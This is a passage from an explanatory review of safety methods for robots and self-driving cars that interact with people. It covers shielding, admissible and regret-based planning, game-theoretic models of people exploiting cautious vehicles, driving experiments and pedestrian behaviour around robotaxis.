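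So the method's safety still depends on a model of the person, even though that model no longer includes the person's aims. Later simulations by Christie and Losey support this. Their 1,089 trials covered nine combinations of how people moved and how the robot expected them to move. Collisions tended to be rarest when people moved as the robot expected, and a pessimistic model made the robot avoid people more often.

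The designer fixes the drone's limit on what a person might do, whereas Tian and colleagues' monitor widens its limits when a driver stops fitting the model. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) widens the robot's safety margin when the robot is less sure what people will do, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

### Assuming only that people avoid disaster

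Instead of limiting how far people depart from a prediction, a designer can limit what they do in an emergency. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, make three assumptions about the person:

- They never choose a plan that could end in a crash if they have one that couldn't.
- When they plan, they allow for the robot's backup action, such as braking gradually in a straight line.
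- If they have no plan that is sure to be safe, they take one of a listed set of backup actions, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering in any direction.

Apart from that, the person may want anything and may choose among safe plans as randomly as they like. The robot can use any controller. Before each action, a program called a shield checks what would happen if the robot took the action and then braked, while the person took any of their backup actions. If both would stop without colliding, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the robot brakes.

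Suppose a robot car wants to pull in ahead of a driver, with both going at 10 metres per second. If the robot's backup is to brake at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres. If the designer assumes that drivers brake at least half as hard, the driver stops within 50 metres, so the shield allows the move only if the gap is at least 25 metres. If the designer assumes that drivers brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more, a gap of 8.3 metres is enough.

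Inala and colleagues prove that the robot never crashes if the assumptions hold and both sides start at rest and apart. When the shield rejects an action, the robot brakes. If the person has kept to their backup actions since the last check that passed, both can still stop safely. If the person has done something else, then by the third assumption they had a safe plan of their own, and by the second, that plan already allows for the robot's braking.

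The second assumption is about the person's beliefs, and it matters because braking is the robot's only defence. A driver who is sure that the car ahead won't brake may follow so closely that braking causes a crash. A slow reaction also breaks the guarantee. If the robot pulls in 8.3 metres ahead and then has to brake, a driver who takes a second to react covers another 10 metres. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared is then too late.

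Inala and colleagues simulated merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. They combined the shield with a controller that ignored people and drove straight for its goal. In 100 runs of each task with simulated people, the shielded robot never crashed. It took only slightly longer than it did without the shield, and was much faster than a controller designed to avoid people.

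Eighteen real people then drove against the robot using a keyboard. The shielded robot was still faster than the cautious controller, but this time it had some unsafe runs, somewhat more than the cautious controller had. Inala and colleagues had chosen the most aggressive settings that were safe with the simulated people, and they suggest more conservative ones in practice.

These crashes don't contradict the proof, because they happened when some people broke its assumptions. That was likely in a keyboard experiment. The researchers told people to put safety first but also to try to beat the robot, and a crash on a screen hurts nobody. People in real cars would have a stronger reason to avoid a crash, but they might also be slower to notice the robot.

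The designer can choose other backup actions where stopping would be dangerous. In further simulations, one robot pulled over to the side of a motorway, and another drove clear of an intersection before braking. Both were always safe with simulated people, but a real driver would have to expect these manoeuvres too.

### When no plan can guarantee success

Sometimes a person can block the robot whatever it does. For example, a robot building an arch out of blocks can't guarantee that it will finish if someone keeps putting the blocks back. A method that looks only for a guaranteed plan finds none, so the robot gives up. In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) ask what the robot should do instead. They presented this University of Colorado work at a conference in August 2025, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) described it in the article *Making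 Robot-Human Interactions Safer*.

The robot and the person take turns, and the robot tries to reach a goal using as little energy as possible. Muvvala and colleagues assume nothing about what the person wants. A winning strategy reaches the goal whatever the person does. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every possible human behaviour and better against at least one.

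In one of their examples, the robot can choose among three strategies:

| Strategy | Energy if the person obstructs | If the person helps | Winning? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but rigid | 10 | No better than the flexible one | Yes | No |
| Safe and flexible | 10 | Less than 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Hopeful | Never finishes | 1 | No | Yes |

The flexible strategy beats the rigid one because it has the same worst case and can take advantage of help. It doesn't beat the hopeful one, which uses less energy when the person helps, so the hopeful strategy is admissible even though it gives up a guarantee of success. To rule out such strategies, Muvvala and colleagues define admissible winning strategies, which never give up a guarantee when the robot has one, and only the flexible strategy qualifies. When no guarantee is available, as with the arch, the robot keeps trying in a way that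 could succeed if the person stopped interfering.

Muvvala and Lahijanian rank the robot's priorities in a companion paper, *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024). The robot guarantees success if it can. If it can't, it makes sure the task never becomes impossible. If it can't do that either, it assumes the person won't take the actions that would ruin the task.

For example, a robot has to dry a block and then arrange it with others, but the person could put the block somewhere the robot can't reach. The robot can't prevent this at the start, so it acts as if the person will cooperate and goes to pick up the block. Once it is holding the block, it can make sure the task stays possible by moving the block to a place where the person can't put it out of reach. Muvvala and Lahijanian note that the first stage can also produce overly optimistic behaviour. The robot might start by fetching another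 block, as if the person will move the first one for it.

### Regret, and whose cost counts

ASME's article describes a robot that gives people a chance to cooperate and "regrets" doing so if they get in the way. That idea comes from the group's earlier paper, *Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022). *Beyond Winning Strategies* leaves combining it with admissibility to future work. Regret is the energy the robot used minus the least it could have used against the same behaviour by the person. In the 2022 paper's example, the robot can build an arch close to the person, who may help or interfere, or out of the person's reach, which takes more energy. Each table cell shows the energy used, with the regret in brackets.

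| | Person cooperates | Person interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Builds near the person | 1 (0) | 7 (2) |
| Builds out of reach | 5 (4) | 5 (0) |

A robot that plans for the upper value builds out of reach, because its worst case there is 5 units of energy instead of 7. A robot that minimises its largest regret builds near the person, because its largest regret there is 2 units instead of 4. As long as it has 7 units of energy, it finishes whether or not the person cooperates. Neither method requires the designer to know how likely people are to cooperate, but minimising regret makes the robot more likely to work near them.

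CU Boulder's *Robot regret* (2025) says that a robot with an admissible strategy gets as much of its task done as possible while minimising harm to people. The mathematics alone doesn't ensure this, because the cost function counts only the robot's energy and assigns zero to the person's actions. A strategy that saves one unit of energy by swinging the arm past someone's face is better by this measure.

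A designer can make avoiding contact with the person part of the task, as Muvvala and colleagues do in a grid simulation where the robot has to avoid the other player. The robot then follows this rule whenever it can guarantee success. But if it can't, and can't keep the task from becoming impossible either, the companion paper's ordering lets it take actions that could fail depending on what the person does. The robot would then treat the risk of hitting someone like the risk of losing a block. To prevent this, the designer would have to enforce the rule separately, for example with a shield, and accept that shield's assumptions about people.

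## People who take advantage of cautious machines

A robot that plans for the worst a person might do treats the person's possible behaviour as fixed. But people learn, and someone who has met many cautious robots may start to push in front of them. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, argue that a machine that always yields can therefore have more crashes than one that sometimes doesn't. Their evidence is a mathematical model. Experiments with people support its assumptions about behaviour better than its conclusion about crashes.

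### Yield or push in

In the model, people and self-driving cars from large populations meet in pairs. Each side either yields ("cooperates") or pushes in ("defects") for the whole meeting. In the worked example, two cars meet on a narrow paved road with gravel on both sides. If both yield, they slow down and pass each other on the paving. If only one yields, it crawls along the gravel while the other drives down the middle at full speed. If neither yields, they squeeze past each other at full speed. Random disturbances, which grow with speed, can push a car onto the gravel, where it may crash if it is going fast.

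The table below shows what Zhang and colleagues call a Type A interaction. Each cell gives the person's reward, the self-driving car's reward, and the probability that either of them crashes.

| | Car yields | Car pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | 65.51, 65.51; risk 0.00078 | 17.93, 96.80; risk 0.00109 |
| Person pushes in | 96.80, 17.93; risk 0.00109 | −69.23, −69.23; risk 0.00147 |

The rewards have the same pattern as in Chicken. According to the extended version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, each reward is the distance a car covers minus the fuel it uses to accelerate, with no term for the risk of a crash. The −69.23 therefore comes from the fuel both cars burn getting back up to speed after straying onto the gravel.

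People change their behaviour according to what has paid off. Let $h$ be the share of meetings in which people yield. One of the three learning rules in the model is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=h\,\big(R_{\text{yield}}-\bar R\big)$$

where $R_{\text{yield}}$ is what yielding currently earns a person and $\bar R$ is what people earn on average. The other two rules differ in detail, but under all three, people yield more often when yielding pays better and less often when pushing in does.

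Against a car that always yields, a person earns 65.51 by yielding and 96.80 by pushing in. This implies the paper's first lemma, that $h$ falls to zero as long as some people push in at the start. If 90 percent of people yield at first, about 81 meetings in 100,000 end in a crash, and this rises to 109 as people learn. The lemma doesn't show how long this takes, because time in the model has no unit.

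### A car that pushes in on purpose

Suppose the car yields with probability $a$ instead. Yielding and pushing in earn a person the same amount when

$$65.51a+17.93(1-a)=96.80a-69.23(1-a)$$

which gives $a\approx0.74$. If people also yield 74 percent of the time, this is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, which Zhang and colleagues use as a second point of comparison.

Their own policy uses the fact that people have no reason to change their behaviour when the car yields 74 percent of the time, however often they yield themselves. The designer can therefore pick a target share $h^*$ and steer people towards it:

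$$a=0.74-G\,(h^*-h)$$

The positive number $G$ sets how strongly the car reacts. In Type A, the best target is for everyone to yield. If 90 percent of people yield and $G$ is 1, the car yields only 64 percent of the time. A person then earns about 48 by yielding and 36 by pushing in. More people therefore learn to yield, and the car gradually returns to yielding 74 percent of the time. The table shows where each policy ends up.

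| Car's policy | Car yields | People yield | Crashes per 100,000 meetings | Person's reward | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 100% | 0% | 109 | 96.8 | 17.9 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 74% | 74% | 95 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Proposed policy | 74% | 100% | 86 | 52.9 | 73.8 |

The proposed policy has the lowest risk and the highest total reward, 126.7 compared with 114.7 for always yielding and 105.9 for the mixed equilibrium. But all the gain goes to the car. The person gets barely more than half the reward they would get with a car that always yields, so people who care only about their own reward would prefer the cautious car.

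The car would also have to ignore its own safety distance in about a quarter of meetings, and the benefit would take time. Always yielding is safer while more than 74 percent of people still yield. If nearly everyone has already learned to push in because a fleet is cautious, a car following the formula would push in every time at first. The risk would then rise to nearly 147 crashes per 100,000 meetings before it fell. The published version of the paper acknowledges that it leaves out such short-term effects.

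### Where always yielding is still safest

Zhang and colleagues define four types of interaction, which differ in how the rewards and risks compare. The table gives crashes per 100,000 meetings once people have stopped changing their behaviour. The last column shows the lowest risk the proposed policy can reach.

| Type | Example | Always yield | Mixed equilibrium | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
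| A | Intersection with stop signs | 109 | 95 | 86 |
| B | Narrow road with falling rocks | 134 | 146 | 134 |
| C | Lane change | 73 | 148 | 73 |
| D | Lane change at high speed | 44 | 67 | 44 |

In Types B and D, a meeting is safest when exactly one side yields. Under falling rocks, two polite drivers spend longer in danger while they work out who goes first. In fast traffic, slowing down can cause a crash. People learn to push in front of a car that always yields, so exactly one side yields every time, and the exploitation makes these meetings safer. In Type D, always yielding also gives the highest total reward, so the proposed policy can't do better. In Type B, always yielding is the safest choice but earns a total reward of only 69, while the proposed policy earns up to 105 at a higher risk.

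The paper correctly counts Type C as another case where always yielding isn't the safest, but the difference is tiny. The car would have to push in almost 99 percent of the time to reduce crashes from 73.0 to 72.8 per 100,000 meetings, and this would mostly change who gives way. So always yielding is noticeably more dangerous in only one of the four types.

All four sets of numbers also come from the narrow-road simulation, run with different speeds, disturbances and fuel costs. The researchers expect the intersection and the lane changes to follow the same pattern, but they did not simulate them.

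### What people have to know, and what they have to ignore

People in the model start to exploit the car only after they have encountered it often enough to be confident that it always yields. This could describe commuters in a city full of robotaxis, but it hardly describes a driver who encounters one on holiday.

They also have to recognise the car as a machine. If they can't, they respond to how often cars in general yield. Suppose human drivers yield 60 percent of the time and self-driving cars always yield. Pushing in becomes worthwhile when cars yield more than 74 percent of the time on average, which happens only once about a third of them are self-driving.

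The result depends most on the assumption that people ignore the risk of a crash. A person who pushes in front of a car that always yields gains 31.29 in reward and adds 0.00031 to the probability of a crash. Someone who considered that risk would keep yielding if avoiding a crash were worth more than about 101,000 to them, roughly a thousand times the reward for the best possible trip down the road. Many drivers would surely say that a crash is worse than that.

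Zhang and colleagues reply that people can't judge such rare events from experience, and that those who do crash may stop driving. The numbers give this some support. A person who pushed in once a day would cause one extra crash about every nine years, and until the first one, pushing in would seem harmless.

### When the car steers itself out of trouble

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which people exploited computer players that always cooperated. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes a later experiment that was closer to driving. Two people at a time steered palm-sized robot cars over the internet, each using the view from their own car's camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road. Each person earned up to $1.50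 a round for reaching the other end quickly, and nothing if they crashed. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75 percent.

Each pair played ten rounds, so the fair way to share the road was to take turns giving way. The main experiment had 240 people and four kinds of car: one with no assistance, one that braked automatically, one that swerved automatically at the last moment, and one that did both. Half of the pairs could send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which people were taking turns.

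| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

If both drivers go straight, automatic steering makes their cars swerve instead of crashing, which loses no more time than swerving by hand. Going straight is therefore never the worse choice, whatever the other driver does. People noticed this, and by the researchers' measure they acted purely in their own interest 79.3 percent of the time with automatic steering, compared with 13.6 percent without assistance. With automatic steering they also drove faster, sent fewer messages, and in 96 to 97 percent of cases did not swerve before the car's warning.

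This supports the idea that people push harder when a machine removes the danger. But automatic steering also significantly reduced collisions, and people earned about 12 cents more per round with it. Unlike in the Type A model, the road became safer and faster even though drivers became less considerate.

Automatic braking had nearly the opposite effects. Exactly one driver gave way in 48.6 percent of rounds, up from 34.6 percent without assistance, but collisions did not fall significantly. After the car stops, its driver still has to decide who goes first. So people don't always take advantage of a cautious machine, and it may matter whether the machine resolves the conflict for them or only gives them more time.

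Shirado and colleagues also switched automatic steering off after five rounds for another 15 pairs. These people then gave way no more often than would be expected if the steering had stayed on. The researchers conclude that the loss of courtesy persists, but they observed only 15 pairs for five more rounds, which is too little to show how long it lasts.

The follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), had 240 people drive either the real robot cars or matching virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting, and purely self-interested driving rose from 19.4 to 66.6 percent. One participant explained, "I knew that the automatic steering would save me". Without assistance, virtual cars crashed in 18.7 to 22.7 percent of rounds and real ones in 10.7 to 11.3 percent, although the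 view and controls were nearly identical. People swerved earlier in virtual cars than in real ones, so the extra crashes don't show that they were more reckless in the virtual setting.

In both experiments, each person shared control of a car with a machine and met another person doing the same. Nobody faced a fully self-driving car, so the results show how people use a safety system in their own car, and only indirectly how they treat another car that drives cautiously.

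### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the same reasoning to people on foot. A pedestrian at a crossing plays Chicken with the driver, and waits partly because the driver might be distracted or unwilling to stop. A self-driving car that avoids all risk removes that danger, so pedestrians can walk out whenever they like.

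Millard-Ball mainly predicts slow cars, not more crashes. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three outcomes he considers possible. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Governments might respond with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for collisions. Or people might keep driving, because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that he also recognises that pedestrians must be able to tell which cars drive themselves. While self-driving cars are rare or look like any other car, it is safer for pedestrians to wait.

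Robotaxis are now common enough in some cities to test the premise that they always yield, and it is at best partly true. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Washington Post columnist Fowler spent a week stepping onto a marked crossing in front of Waymo's robotaxis and recorded more than a dozen that didn't stop. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks* notes that none of the cars hit him and that some of his friends found them too careful on quiet streets.

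Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that a researcher in the city saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. These changes fit Millard-Ball's argument that pure caution is a handicap in traffic, although Waymo says it wants its cars to blend in and be more predictable.

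The injury figures show no sign that exploitation has made robotaxis more dangerous than human drivers. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, according to GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025). But the rate might be even lower if people didn't take advantage of the cars, and a comparison with human drivers can't measure that effect. Injury figures also leave out close calls. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

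There is some evidence that pedestrians are more careful around self-driving cars. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones, perhaps because they weren't sure how the automated vehicles would react. However, these were simulated encounters generated by a learning algorithm. Caution that comes from unfamiliarity could also fade with experience, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts.

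The closest thing to a direct test is *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, in which the vehicle chose at random between full and half speed, with probabilities taken from a mixed equilibrium. A small chance of not yielding was meant to stop pedestrians from always claiming priority. All the participants in the three emergency stops later said that they had been deliberately testing the human operator, who they knew would always give way, and that they would have been less aggressive without one. However, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so even a collision would have been gentle. The researchers also fitted one curve to all the crossings together, which can't show whether people grew bolder with practice.

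### Safe and hard to exploit, if the other side is careful too

*Turning Safety into Competence*, the 2026 paper that trains a fallback policy against an adversary, also proves that a robot can be safe without being exploitable. The theorem covers zero-sum contests, such as two four-legged robots each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A player that breaks a safety rule, for example by falling over or causing a collision, loses at once. The exploitability of the robot's policy $\pi_R$ is

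$$V^*-\min_{\pi_H}J(\pi_R,\pi_H)$$

where $V^*$ is the robot's payoff at equilibrium and $J$ is its payoff when the opponent uses $\pi_H$. At zero, no opponent can push the robot below its equilibrium payoff.

The theorem requires a perfect safety filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if the player can still avoid failure afterwards, whatever the opponent does. Suppose both players act through such filters and have reached an equilibrium. If one of them could do better with another safe policy, the filter would leave that policy unchanged, so the player could gain by switching to it, which contradicts the equilibrium. Each policy therefore has zero exploitability, as long as the opponent also uses only safe actions.

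That last condition excludes the people who worry Zhang and colleagues and Millard-Ball. A pedestrian who walks out in front of a moving car is relying on the car to stop, so the action is safe only if the car does stop. At the single-lane bridge, two drivers who may use only safe actions must both swerve, and neither can exploit the other. If one of them drops the restriction and goes straight, that driver gains 1 and the careful one loses 1. The theorem shows that a robot loses nothing by using a filter against an equally careful opponent, but the dispute is about opponents who are less careful because the robot has a filter.

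The experiments partly address this, because some of the simulated opponents had no filter. The strongest opponent's win rate against the new robot was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points higher against robots trained by other methods. Adding the same filter to those other robots after training made them safer but hardly improved their results, because they had not learned to play with a filter and kept proposing actions that it had to override. This suggests that adding caution after training may do more to make robots easy to exploit than caution itself does.

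In a real test against a human opponent, a robot trained with the filter reached its line in seven of ten attacks and held the person off in seven of ten defences. It broke a safety rule in three of the 20 rounds, so the filter was far from perfect. How an imperfect filter affects the theorem is still an open question.

These games also penalise recklessness, because a robot that causes a collision loses. When two robots collide, the one that was moving faster towards the other is at fault. On a street, the car would nearly always be at fault under that rule, even if the pedestrian had stepped out without warning. If the car stops in time, the pedestrian gets across sooner and faces no penalty.
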